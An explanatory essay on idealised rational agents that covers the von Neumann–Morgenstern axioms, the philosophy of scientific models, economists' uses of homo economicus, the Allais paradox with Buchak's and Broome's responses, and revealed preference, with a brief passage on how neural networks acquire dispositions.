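# Idealised rational agent models: built as tools or abstracted from observed systems

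## What is an idealised rational agent, and how is a model of one made?

An idealised rational agent is an imaginary decision-maker whose beliefs, preferences and choices satisfy exact consistency conditions that no real person, animal, firm or machine fully meets. Its preferences never form a cycle, its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and it always picks the option that ranks highest given those beliefs and preferences. Economists use such agents to model markets. Philosophers use them to work out what rational belief and choice would be, and researchers in agent foundations (conceptual and mathematical work on what agents are, mostly with advanced AI in mind) use them to reason about machines. The best-known example is *homo economicus*, or economic man. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* describes him as having complete information about his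 options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve any optimisation problem needed to find the best one.

A model of an idealised rational agent can be constructed or abstracted. A theorist constructs one by writing down the consistency conditions first and only afterwards comparing a real system with them. An observer abstracts one from an existing system by recording what it does, then omitting or simplifying most of the detail until little remains except beliefs, preferences and choices. Both methods can produce the same mathematics, so it helps to understand the mathematics before asking what difference the method makes.

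### Preferences and the four axioms

The starting point is preference, a ranking of options as better, worse or equally good. The options are prospects: lists of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that more preferred outcomes get higher numbers. The expected utility of a prospect is then the average of those numbers, weighted by probability:

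EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that rational people maximise this quantity. Taken cold, the proposal is a bit odd. Where do the numbers come from, and why multiply and add them rather than do something else? The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the standard answer in 1944. They began with bare preferences, no numbers anywhere, and imposed four axioms:

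- Completeness: for any two prospects P and Q, the agent prefers P, prefers Q, or is indifferent. "I can't compare them" is not an available answer.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes P at least as much as Q, and Q at least as much as R, likes P at least as much as R.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers P to Q and Q to R, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which it is indifferent between Q for certain and a gamble that yields P with probability p and R otherwise.
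- Independence: the agent's preference between P and Q stays the same when each becomes one branch of a larger gamble, with the same non-zero probability and the same third prospect R on the other branch.

Their representation theorem connects these to the formula. An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function such that the agent likes P at least as much as Q if and only if P has at least as high an expected utility. Note how little this involves. The agent need not calculate anything, or have heard of utility. If its preferences have the right pattern, then somebody can describe it as an expected-utility maximiser, and that is all the theorem establishes. (The description isn't unique, either.)

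Theorists have tried dropping each axiom. Without completeness, an agent can be undecided between two options without being indifferent; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls completeness "more mathematical convenience than principle of rationality". Without transitivity, its preferences can form cycles. Without continuity, it can care infinitely more about one thing than another, so that no chance of the lesser good, however large, makes up for any loss of the greater. Without independence, the value of a gamble need not rise linearly with the probability of winning. Psychologists and economists who want to describe how people actually gamble have mostly dropped independence.

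### The book and the holiday

Suppose someone is indifferent between a book for certain and a 60% chance of a holiday, with nothing otherwise. Put the holiday at 1 and nothing at 0. That is a free choice of scale, like the choice of zero and degree on a thermometer. The gamble has expected utility 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and since the person is indifferent, the book must have the same. So the book gets utility 0.6. (This doesn't mean that the book gives 60% of the pleasure of the holiday. The number records a rate at which the person would trade a certainty for a risk.)

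A theorist could also stipulate the three numbers before meeting anybody. It follows that the agent takes the gamble when the chance of the holiday is 70% and takes the book when it is 50%. A half chance of the book is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the agent is indifferent between that and a 30% chance of the holiday. A coin toss between the book and the holiday is worth 0.8, so the agent prefers it to any chance of the holiday below 80%. These results are about an imaginary agent, so no observation could refute them.

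An experimenter can arrive at the same 0.6 by observing a real person's choices. She offers the person either the book or a ticket that gives some chance of winning the holiday, and varies the odds. The person takes the ticket at 90%, 80% and 70%, takes the book at 50% and 40%, and shows no preference at 60%, so the experimenter records 0.6. This assumes that choices made over an afternoon all express one set of preferences. But the axioms only constrain preferences at a single time, and people change their minds, so even a cycle in the recorded choices wouldn't by itself prove that the person was ever inconsistent.

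Then she offers a choice between a 50% chance of the book and a 25% chance of the holiday, and the person chooses the chance of the holiday. That option has an expected utility of 0.25, while the chance of the book has 0.3. The numbers alone don't determine whether the person or the experimenter made a mistake. If 0.6 was part of a standard of consistent choice, and the person accepts it as a fair statement of what they want, then the person did. But if 0.6 was meant to describe the person, the mistake is the experimenter's, because either she has the wrong number or at least one of the axioms is false of this person.

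Unlike the holiday ticket, most decisions don't come with printed odds, so the probabilities in the formula have to be the agent's own credences, its degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. Here too, the same mathematics can be used to describe credences or to criticise them. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in which a man called Yasho is more confident that Sonya is a political activist and an accountant than that she is an accountant. A function from propositions to numbers can represent Yasho's credences. But they are incoherent, because the first proposition entails the second, and under the laws of probability a proposition can't have a lower probability than one that entails it.

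An agent that fully obeyed those same laws would also be certain of every logical truth, and its credences would respect every entailment, however long the proof. The statistician Leonard Savage, who did much to build the theory, worried about this in 1967. To comply, someone who had to bet on a remote digit of π would need to compute it, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage wanted the theory to allow for the effort of thinking, but suspected that any attempt would lead to paradox.

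### Models, targets and deliberate falsehoods

What should one make of a theory of belief that has such an obviously false consequence? Roussos's answer is to treat it as a model, in the scientist's sense, and he introduces the idea with a fish pond. He watches the fish for a few generations and sees that numbers grow from week to week until crowding sets in. He then writes

N(t+1) = 4N(t)(1 − N(t))

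where N is the number of fish as a fraction of what the pond can hold, and t counts weeks. The pond is the target, the real system he wants to know about. The model is the simplified population that the equation specifies, and from here on he studies it in place of the pond. Start at a tenth of capacity and the following weeks come out at 0.36, 0.92 and 0.29: growth, then crowding, then a crash. The fish in the equation don't vary in size, nobody catches any of them, and time moves in jumps of a week. He chose the 4 to suit this pond and makes no claim about others.

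If the model pond instead starts at exactly half capacity, it is full after one week, empty after two, and stays empty forever. No sensible person would expect that of the real pond. Philosophers of science call such by-products artefacts, and a modeller needs some way of telling them from results to take seriously. Roussos uses the term "key", as on a map, for the usually unwritten understanding of which features of the model to read back into the target. Similarly, Titelbaum (2021), in *Normative Modeling*, counts a formal framework, an interpretation and a domain of applicability among the elements of any model. On this view, certainty about every digit of π can be an artefact. Philosophers who use the standard theory of credence may disown that certainty and keep using the theory for problems where the artefact does no harm.

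Idealisations depart from reality in two ways. A Galilean idealisation distorts a feature of the target, as when a physicist treats a slope as frictionless. An Aristotelian idealisation omits a feature, as when an astronomer tracks the positions of planets and ignores their composition. The model of an idealised agent contains many idealisations of both kinds. Roussos classes infinitely fine credences in every proposition as Galilean, since people don't have them. The restriction to belief and desire is Aristotelian, since it leaves out the rest of a person's psychology.

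Many authors call omission "abstraction" and keep "idealisation" for distortion. In *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, Godfrey-Smith (2006) says that an abstract description leaves things out but is still literally true, while an idealised one ascribes to a thing features that it clearly lacks. This usage is cleaner, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* lists several philosophers who allow an abstraction to be false, for instance when it neglects a factor that makes a causal difference. Godfrey-Smith himself concedes that the distinction is hard to maintain once a description includes an equation. A description of somebody's choices can easily leave out tiredness. But if tiredness affects those choices and the formula for expected utility has no term for it, anyone who predicts with the formula is falsely treating tiredness as though it made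 no difference.

### Volterra's fish and Mendeleev's cards

*Models and Fictions in Science* (Godfrey-Smith, 2009) describes how scientists learn about real systems indirectly, by studying imaginary ones. They specify a system in words or mathematics, work out how it would behave, and then look for similarities between it and a real target. Examples include ideal gases, frictionless planes and the wholly rational, self-interested agents of the social sciences. Godfrey-Smith thinks scientists treat these systems much as readers treat the contents of a novel, as things that don't exist but would be concrete if they did. Fictional things can also resemble real ones in informative ways, as the farm in *Animal Farm* resembles Soviet Russia.

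Weisberg (2004), in *Who is a Modeler?*, sets this detour against a more direct way of theorising. His modeller is the mathematician Vito Volterra. After the First World War the biologist Umberto D'Ancona found a puzzle in the records of Adriatic fish markets. Fishing had fallen off during the war, yet squid and several kinds of cod had become scarcer, while sharks and rays had increased. Volterra, his father-in-law, imagined one population of prey (V) and one of predators (P), with only a few properties each:

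dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = baVP − mP

Here r is the growth rate of the prey when there are no predators, m the death rate of the predators, a the rate of capture, and b the rate at which captured prey turn into new predators. Setting both equations to zero gives the average populations, P = r/a for predators and V = m/ab for prey, so the ratio of predators to prey is rb/m. Fishing lowers r and raises m, which lowers the ratio. By studying two imaginary populations, Volterra could therefore conclude that a war that keeps fishing boats in harbour raises the ratio of sharks to their prey.

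Dmitri Mendeleev built the periodic table by writing the names and properties of the known elements on cards and rearranging them. He set aside most of what chemists knew about each element, such as its colour and melting point, and kept its atomic weight, its combining ratio and the crystal shapes of its salts. The table had gaps, and for one of them he predicted an element of atomic weight 68. Gallium, discovered in 1875, was measured at 69.9. Weisberg calls this method abstract direct representation, because it leaves out many properties but describes real elements rather than imaginary ones.

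The distinction between constructed and abstracted agents seems to hold up better between steps in a piece of work than between kinds of scientist. Even the fish-pond equation contains a 4 that came from watching fish. The theorist who stipulates 0.6 seems at first to work like Volterra, and the experimenter who extracts 0.6 from a record of choices more like Mendeleev, but the history is less tidy. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2016), in *Modelling as Indirect Representation?*, went back to Volterra's papers and found that he set out to isolate the real causes at work in the sea, and turned to a hypothetical system because the real one was too complex for his mathematics. Alfred Lotka had already reached equations of the same form from a general scheme that he based on the chemistry of reactions. Weisberg's 2013 book no longer sets Volterra against Mendeleev.

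### Origin, use and correspondence

Two people who disagree about whether a system "is" an expected-utility maximiser may be answering different questions. One question is whether the model came from axioms, observation, or both. The origin affects how much evidence supports the model so far. A utility of 0.6 is supported by some choices if an experimenter inferred it, but by none if it was stipulated. The mathematics doesn't reveal the model's origin, as the example of Lotka and Volterra shows, and the origin doesn't limit how the model can be used later.

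The model's purpose is a separate question. People use idealised agents to judge choices, to find out what a proposed norm would commit someone to or where a real chooser departs from it, to make predictions, and as a target for the design of something they are building. According to Roussos, Titelbaum calls a model normative when it attempts to fit normative facts, such as the fact that believing a contradiction is irrational. Roussos thinks that only the user's purpose determines whether a model is normative, and his cases are persuasive. Savage presented his theory as an account of rational choice, but economists use it to predict what people buy. An architect's drawing of a future building becomes the standard by which the client judges the builders. A purely descriptive model of how the Buddha lived becomes a norm when someone resolves to live that way.

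He also catches a real muddle here. Some economists say that they are only describing behaviour and then defend transitivity on the ground that people's preferences ought to be transitive. That would be a reason for using it as a standard. For a description they need it to be roughly true of people. (It might be roughly true *because* people accept the norm, but then that is a claim about people, and somebody has to check it.)

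The remaining question is whether the parts of the model correspond to anything in the target. Chemists, for example, model the bond between two atoms as a spring without thinking that the bond contains a coil. Godfrey-Smith (2005), in *Folk Psychology as a Model*, points out that two scientists can apply the same model to the same target and disagree completely about this correspondence. One may treat the model as an input-output device for making predictions, while the other takes it to represent the target's inner workings faithfully. He calls these different construals of the model, and he applies the idea to the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, which most of us do without settling on a construal.

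The temptation to look for the coil is stronger with agents. If we sum up a person's choices in the number 0.6, the choices alone don't show that a liking for the book, of strength 0.6, exists inside the person and produces them. There may be such a liking, but people naturally start speaking of one once they have the number. Godfrey-Smith describes treating a statistic that summarises a system as a working part of it as a characteristic error in work with abstractions. His example is the geneticist Richard Lewontin's critique of heritability.

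A neural network is a very long calculation containing adjustable numbers, called parameters, of which a large language model has billions. They start out more or less random. A training program runs the calculation on an example and scores the output. For a language model, the score at first depends on how much probability the network gave to the word that actually came next in some text, and later often on whether its answer earned a reward. The program then uses calculus to find which way to change each parameter to improve the score, adjusts them all slightly, and repeats the process with an enormous number of examples. Nobody writes down what the network is to do when somebody offers it a book or a ticket for a holiday, and the finished parameters don't read as a list of instructions. They determine the network's dispositions, meaning what it would do in each situation, whether or not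 the situation ever arises, but people have to discover those dispositions afterwards by testing the network or analysing the calculation. Good training scores can also leave open which goals, if any, the network has. An engineer who wanted a network to value the book at 0.6 could design the training for that, but to find out whether it had worked, she would have to offer the network tickets at various odds and record its choices.

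## What have economists and decision theorists used such agents for?

Economic man began as an abstraction from real people. In an 1836 essay, John Stuart Mill proposed that political economy should consider human beings only as creatures who want wealth and can judge how best to get it. He also included two other motives, dislike of work and the wish to enjoy luxuries now, because they constantly conflict with the desire for wealth. He left out the rest of human nature, but said no economist had ever been absurd enough to think people were really like this. He thought that the desire for wealth was real, that anyone could find it by looking inward, and that in a real market it would operate alongside the motives he had omitted. To predict anything, an economist had to add those "disturbing causes" back in.

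William Stanley Jevons, who wanted economics to be a mathematical science, exaggerated how precisely people weigh benefits. In his *Theory of Political Economy* (1871), a person with a stock of barley divides it between uses such as beer, bread and cattle feed so that the last small portion gives equal benefit in each. If the last portion did more good as bread than as beer, the person would gain by moving some barley from beer to bread. Households do something a bit like this, but nobody does it exactly.

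Frank Knight went further in 1921 and assumed that everyone was completely rational and fully knew the consequences of their acts. He needed agents this unrealistic for his argument about where profit comes from. Competition among such people would push prices down to costs and leave no profit. Real businesses do make profits, so Knight looked for the source of profit in something he had assumed away, and settled on the kind of uncertainty that nobody can put odds on.

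In an essay written in 1926, Frank Ramsey used an agent with no particular motive to measure degrees of belief. He assumed that people act in whatever way they think most likely to get them what they want. He admitted that psychologists had abandoned this theory, but thought it close enough to the truth for his purposes. He then derived numbers for both belief and desire from axioms about preferences between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern needed numerical payoffs for their theory of games, in which players may choose at random. They took the probabilities as given and derived the payoffs from their four axioms. Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derived probabilities as well as utilities by showing that an agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms maximises expected utility relative to a utility function and a set of credences.

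An agent like this can want wealth, the good of others, or a lawn with an even number of blades of grass. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007), in *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, therefore call utility maximisation a template. It has almost no testable consequences until someone specifies what the agents want, what they believe and what they think their options are. Economists officially infer preferences from observed choices, but in practice they mostly fill in the template from ordinary knowledge of people, such as that consumers prefer more to less. So even when economists start from the axioms, a usable model of a market still contains a good deal abstracted from human beings.

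Savage didn't think anyone could apply his theory to everything at once. In his best-known example, a cook making an omelette has five good eggs in a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| | Sixth egg is good | Sixth egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash |
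| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, a good egg wasted | five-egg omelette |

Savage called a simplified decision problem a "small world". He contrasted two proverbs, "look before you leap" and "cross that bridge when you come to it". Taken to its extreme, the first would mean choosing a single plan for your whole life that covered every possible event. Savage thought this was ridiculous, since nobody could plan even a picnic that way. He meant the theory for problems small enough to look over. But he couldn't give a rule for what a small world may leave out, and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience. This is a substantial gap, because if a cook's decision table omits salmonella, the theory can recommend a choice that is best according to the table but makes people ill.

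The philosopher Daniel Greco has suggested that people with limited computing power could reason with small-world models too, and that there is no need to attribute all-or-nothing beliefs to them. Thorstad, in *Idealization in epistemology*, a review of Greco's 2023 book of the same name, thinks the evidence is too mixed to support this. Many of the best accounts of human reasoning still use all-or-nothing beliefs. Accounts based on credences are popular for perception and memory, but have been much less successful at explaining how people monitor their own thinking.

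### Why use an agent that nobody resembles?

Milton Friedman gave the most famous answer in 1953, arguing that a theory's assumptions don't have to be true provided that its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. In his examples, leaves grow on a tree as if each one were seeking as much sunlight as it could get, given its neighbours' positions, and an expert billiard player makes his shots as if he could solve the equations for the balls' paths. Similarly, he said, firms behave as if they calculated how to maximise their expected returns, partly because those that behave otherwise tend to go out of business.

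Lehtinen and Kuorikoski defend part of this. A model can credit people with thoughts they never have and still correctly describe what they do, as with the billiard player. If the result depends only on what people do, the false psychology is harmless. But "as if" can cover several different claims, which Roussos sets out with an example from the philosopher Alan Musgrave. A physicist who leaves out air resistance may think it makes no noticeable difference, may intend the result only for cases where it makes none, or may know it matters but leave it out until she has solved the easier problem. These claims need different evidence, and an economist who says only "as if" hasn't specified which evidence is relevant.

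The philosopher Daniel Hausman compared Friedman's position to buying a used car after a test drive and seeing no need to look under the bonnet. The test drive would be enough if it covered every condition in which the buyer will use the car. But economists often want to predict what will happen after a policy changes. A model's good record under the old policy is weak evidence that it will predict well under the new one, unless economists know why its earlier predictions were good.

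William Niskanen explained the growth of the public sector with a model in which officials maximise their budgets and each bureau bargains with a single sponsor, such as a legislature. He concluded that bureaus produce more than the sponsor wants. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski point out that this doesn't follow unless officials really do maximise budgets, and they give reasons to doubt that they do. The sponsor controls the money, and an ambitious manager may win promotion to another bureau by cutting her own bureau's budget. Even if public spending grew exactly as Niskanen expected, that wouldn't show that officials' ambitions had caused it. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski generally advise changing a doubtful assumption to see whether the result still holds. If it does, it doesn't matter that the assumption is false.

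Allan Gibbard and Hal Varian (1978) argued that some economic models are caricatures rather than attempted approximations. A caricature deliberately distorts a situation to bring out one feature, as a cartoonist enlarges a politician's nose. Knight's all-knowing traders would be a fair example. Objecting to the distortion itself is less useful than building a different caricature of the same feature and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

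But an exaggerated assumption can produce a model's conclusion by itself. Suppose Ann ranks three policies X, Y, Z; Bob ranks them Y, Z, X; and Cath ranks them Z, X, Y. Majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, so the group's preferences form a cycle. According to Roussos, William Gehrlein found in 1983 that such cycles become more likely as the population grows, which caused some alarm about democracy. Real elections seldom produce them, however. Gehrlein had assumed that every ranking is equally likely, and Christian List later proved that certain departures from this assumption, however slight, make the chance of a cycle vanish in large populations. Varying the model reveals the problem only if somebody thinks of changing that particular assumption, because models that share it would all give Gehrlein's result.

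Robert Sugden (2000) thought that economists learn about the world from a model much as they might learn about one city from another. One of his examples is George Akerlof's model of the used-car market (1970), in which sellers know the quality of their cars and buyers don't. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and a car of quality x is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so both could gain from a sale. But at any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars are worth less than p to them will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody will pay p. Above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No price therefore produces a sale. Akerlof didn't fit these numbers to any real market. Sugden calls such a model a "credible world", meaning that it is imaginary but coherent, and fits what we know about how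 things happen, so it could be real in the way that a realistic novel could be true.

A city that someone has studied is real, unlike the market in Akerlof's story. A story can seem credible because somebody tells it well or because it suits what its readers already believe, and neither is evidence about actual markets. People in fact buy many used cars. Akerlof's defenders can reply that guarantees, inspections and dealers' reputations keep the market open. They may well be right, but finding out requires observing the market.

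Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics*, propose that economists can be useful by criticising arguments, even where they can't predict. Most situations allow several plausible abstractions. By their definitions, a theory predicts an outcome if the outcome follows in all of these abstractions, and it provides a criticism of an argument if the argument fails in at least one. For example, a government might estimate the revenue from a new tax by multiplying the rate by current sales. An economist can object that people will probably buy less, without knowing how much less.

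Economists and decision theorists also describe a simple bank run in which two depositors can each leave their money in the bank or withdraw it. If both leave it, each gets 10. If both withdraw, each gets 2. If only one withdraws, that one gets 8 and the other gets nothing. A depositor who expects the other to stay does better to stay, getting 10 instead of 8, but one who expects the other to withdraw does better to withdraw, getting 2 instead of 0. So a run is possible even though both depositors do best when both leave their money in. Nobody can tell from the game whether there will be one.

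This requires so little of the agents that it is probably the safest use for them. Its weakness is that it depends on what counts as plausible. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If the players care only about money, game theory predicts that the first will make a low offer and the second will accept it. Gilboa and colleagues observe that this prediction no longer follows if pride or fairness also affects the players' utilities. But somebody can nearly always add something to the utilities. If every addition counts as plausible, hardly any argument survives, and an economist can fault any policy she dislikes without learning anything about it. Deciding which abstractions are plausible takes evidence about people, which the definitions don't supply.

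### Advice from a false description

Decision theorists also use these agents to advise people on what to choose. Beck and Jahn (2021), in *Normative Models and Their Success*, discuss an experiment that Han Bleichrodt and colleagues published in 2001. Participants ranked medical treatments. Some treatments gave a definite number of extra years of life, while others gave extra years only with some probability and might instead kill the patient at once. From the answers, the researchers estimated a model based on cumulative prospect theory, in which people weight probabilities unevenly and treat losses differently from gains. They regarded this model as the accurate description, and derived an expected-utility model from it to work out how each participant *should* have ranked the treatments. Their larger aim was to help professionals, such as doctors, who have to choose on a client's behalf.

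The researchers themselves consider the expected-utility model the less accurate description of a patient, so she may ask why she should listen to it. Beck and Jahn think that not every difference between her and the model is a mistake on her part, and they use a distinction from the philosopher Mark Colyvan to explain why. A normative idealisation is false of people but describes how they ought to be. A descriptive idealisation is merely false, and theorists usually adopt it because it makes the mathematics easier.

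Of the four axioms, they are confident only that transitivity is a norm. Philosophers still argue about whether independence is one, but it is convenient either way because it lets theorists compare differences in utility. Completeness requires a patient to be able to compare any two outcomes, and they see no general reason why she must. Continuity requires her preferences to be implausibly fine-grained, but it gives economists a utility function on which they can do calculus. Colyvan thinks that a great many so-called norms of rationality are conveniences of this sort, like the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids are incompressible.

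In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) grants all the axioms and still finds a problem. In one example, someone chooses between three flats. The small flat has a medium commute and is close to nature. The medium-sized flat has a short commute and is far from nature. The large flat has a long commute and is at a medium distance from nature. The medium-sized flat beats the small one on size and commute, the large flat beats the medium-sized one on size and nature, and the small flat beats the large one on commute and nature. Someone who prefers whichever flat is better on most of these considerations will have cyclical preferences, for the same reason as Ann, Bob and Cath.

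To satisfy transitivity, she has to give up at least one of the three preferences. The axiom doesn't determine which one, and what she cares about may not either. Some economists practise "preference purification": they correct a person's recorded choices until they fit the axioms, and treat the result as what is good for the person by her own lights. Critics object that this presupposes a rational agent hidden inside a psychological shell. Thoma reads the purifiers more charitably, as looking for the preferences the person would have if she were rational, but argues that the search is futile when there is no single set of such preferences. An economist can then either leave the ranking partly undetermined, or defer less to people's own wishes and appeal to an objective standard of what is good for them. If Thoma is right, the calculation about life-years may give a patient an exact answer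 that nothing in her own attitudes supports.

Philosophers who use probability theory to work out what people ought to believe are in a similar position. Roussos argues that they must either be offering a theory or admit that they are modelling. If they are offering a theory, they must mean every consequence of it literally, including that mathematicians were irrational for being unsure of Fermat's Last Theorem before anyone had proved it. If they reply that certainty about every theorem isn't a norm, their theory contains a falsehood, and they have no method for sorting the consequences to believe from the ones to ignore. They could restrict the theory to agents who know all of logic, but there are no such agents. If they admit that they are modelling, they can work with useful falsehoods, as scientists have long done.

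A modeller who can disown any awkward result does seem able to escape criticism. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe rejects this option and wants readers to take every implication of her account of vague language literally. Roussos wants modellers to state their key (which features of the model carry over to the target) openly and in advance, so that critics can hold them to it.

He works out such a key for the completeness requirement. Suppose someone is more confident of rain than of snow, and more confident of snow than of hail, but has never compared rain with hail. The standard model doesn't allow such gaps, but its users can agree to read it as a model of the person's beliefs after she has filled them in. On this reading, she is not at fault for the missing comparison unless her existing beliefs would force her to break transitivity when she made it. Since she may be able to fill the gaps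 in different ways, with different numbers, users should rely on the comparisons she has made and not on the exact credences.

Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, tries to keep principles that are literally true. He treats a model as a possible world, or a set of them, in which the idealisations hold (an idea he credits to Sugden). The principle is then that a rational choice maximises utility if agents have certain powers and information. Real people who fail to maximise utility often have good excuses, such as being unable to identify the best option, and the idealisations rule these out.

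Theorists can then remove idealisations one at a time. Without full information, for example, the agent maximises expected utility. If she also can't take in a whole possible world at once, she can limit her evaluation to the events that differ between her options, because events common to all of them, including the entire past, can't affect the ranking. The approach is attractive where it works, but Roussos is pessimistic about it in general, since scientists have often found idealisations impossible to remove. Greco, as Thorstad reports, found that a correction can backfire. Some theorists think it unrealistic that two people could know that they know that they know, and so on for ever, so they stop the series after a few steps, but on at least one common measure this makes the agent more complex.

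For Titelbaum, a model that gives advice succeeds if it fits the normative facts. Roussos amends this because modellers have no direct access to such facts. They work instead from considered judgements, which serve as measurements and may be wrong. Beck and Jahn tentatively suggest that a good model captures a pattern in the verdicts we are already sure of and extends it to cases where we aren't sure. They prefer this to the view that a model works like an argument, with assumptions that justify its conclusions. That view is hard to maintain when some of the assumptions are false and nobody defends them as norms. On their preferred account, a model needn't contain any norms. Roussos notes that even a machine-learning system nobody can interpret would qualify if it fitted the verdicts.

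Roussos objects that Beck and Jahn give no reason to expect the pattern to continue, and that without one they can't say where it stops holding or explain why a new verdict is correct. The used car example has the same problem, with prices in place of verdicts. The objection seems serious, although their account means they don't have to defend continuity as a requirement of rationality.

### The Allais choices

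In the early 1950s the French economist Maurice Allais devised some choices that challenged the standard theory. A person will draw one ticket from a box of 100. She first chooses between options A and B, and then, separately, between C and D. The prizes are in millions of euros.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
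| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose A, because a million for certain is too good to risk. They also choose D, because they will probably get nothing either way and a 10% chance of five million looks better than an 11% chance of one. If the chooser maximises expected utility, her preference for A over B means that

u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1)

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides gives

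0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Her preference for D over C means that

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0)

and subtracting 0.89u(0) gives

0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

This contradicts the result for A and B. No choice of utilities can help, however little the chooser cares about the extra four million.

Savage at first preferred A and D, but he changed his mind after setting out the choices in a table like the one above. On tickets 12 to 100, the choice between A and B makes no difference, and neither does the choice between C and D. On the other eleven tickets, C is the same as A, and D is the same as B. So anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D, and Savage decided that his preference for D had been an error. But when the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people written arguments for both sides in the 1970s, many continued to violate the axiom.

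Lara Buchak thinks that such people may be perfectly rational, and that the independence axiom is wrong. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she allows an agent to care about how a gamble's outcomes are spread, as well as how good each one is. To value a gamble, start with the utility of its worst outcome and add each possible step up from there. Expected utility theory multiplies each step by the probability p of getting at least that far. Buchak multiplies it by r(p), a function that represents the agent's attitude to risk. For a cautious agent r(p) might be p². With u(0) = 0, u(1) = 1 and u(5) = 2, the four options come out as follows:

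- A = 1
- B = 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901
- C = 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- D = 0.10² × 2 = 0.02

So this agent takes A and D. An expected-utility maximiser with the same utilities would take B and D.

But suppose somebody who has seen the ticket offers to tell the cautious agent whether it is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, A and B pay the same. If it is, A is still worth 1, while B is now a 10/11 chance of five million, worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. Whatever she heard, she would like B at least as much as A, but without the news she chooses A. Defenders of independence take this to show that something is wrong with her preferences. Buchak replies that before the news the agent is evaluating the whole gamble, including the small chance of getting nothing when she could have had a certain million, and accepts that such agents can have reason to turn down free information.

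John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), shows how to keep independence without finding fault with the chooser. The table may describe the outcomes too coarsely. Someone who takes B and draws ticket 1 ends up with nothing after turning down a certain million, which is a horrible thing to have to remember. Someone who takes D and draws ticket 1 ends up with nothing, but she was expecting that. If the regret is part of the outcome, getting nothing from B needs a utility of its own, u(0\*), and the inequality for A over B becomes

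0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0\*) + 0.10u(5).

This is compatible with a preference for D over C as long as u(0\*) is low enough. If u(5) = 2, u(0\*) has to be below −9, so the regret must be more than nine times as bad as winning a million is good, which seems like a lot. If five million is only slightly better than one, say u(5) = 1.2, then u(0\*) only has to be below −1, which is easier to believe.

If outcomes were described finely enough, no choices would ever violate the axioms. To prevent this, Broome adds the rule that two outcomes count as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other. This blocks silly redescriptions, but to apply the rule, one must already know which preferences are rational, and the axioms were supposed to help with that.

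Savage, Buchak and Broome can all accept the algebra. It shows that the choices A and D, the expected-utility formula and a single utility for getting nothing are jointly inconsistent, but giving up any one of them restores consistency. Fitting a model to our judgements, as Beck and Jahn recommend, doesn't settle which one to give up. If we are already sure that it's reasonable to choose A and D, expected utility doesn't fit our judgements. If we treat the Allais choices as an unclear case, expected utility may fit all the clear cases, and extending it to this one would imply that the chooser is wrong. We have to decide which kind of case this is before fitting the model. It would help to know whether the chooser still wants D after studying the table and how bad she would feel if she took B and drew ticket 1, but these facts wouldn't settle whether it is reasonable to feel that bad.

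## Can beliefs and preferences be read off behaviour?

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing consumer theory on what people buy, without any claims about what goes on in their minds. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, her purchase reveals that she prefers the one she bought. Economists call this approach revealed preference. Before inferring a utility function this way, an observer has to check that the purchases are consistent with one another.

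Suppose an apple costs €1 and a loaf costs €2, and a shopper spends €10 on 2 apples and 4 loaves. A week later the prices have swapped, and she spends €10 on 4 apples and 2 loaves. In the first week the second basket would have cost only €8. She could have bought it and had €2 left for more apples, so if she prefers more food to less, she must prefer the first basket. But in the second week the first basket would have cost €8, so by the same reasoning she must prefer the second. No utility function that rises with the amount of food fits both purchases.

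If she had bought mostly whatever was cheap, say 6 apples and 2 loaves one week and 2 apples and 6 loaves the other, her choices would not conflict, but we would learn little from them about her preferences. Each basket would have cost €14 at the other week's prices, more than she could afford, so she never rejected either one in favour of the other.

Samuelson's condition rules out reversals between two baskets, but longer cycles cause the same problem. In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite record of purchases contains no cycle of any length (strictly, none in which at least one rejected basket was cheaper than the one she bought), then some utility function that rises with the quantity of every good fits the whole record.

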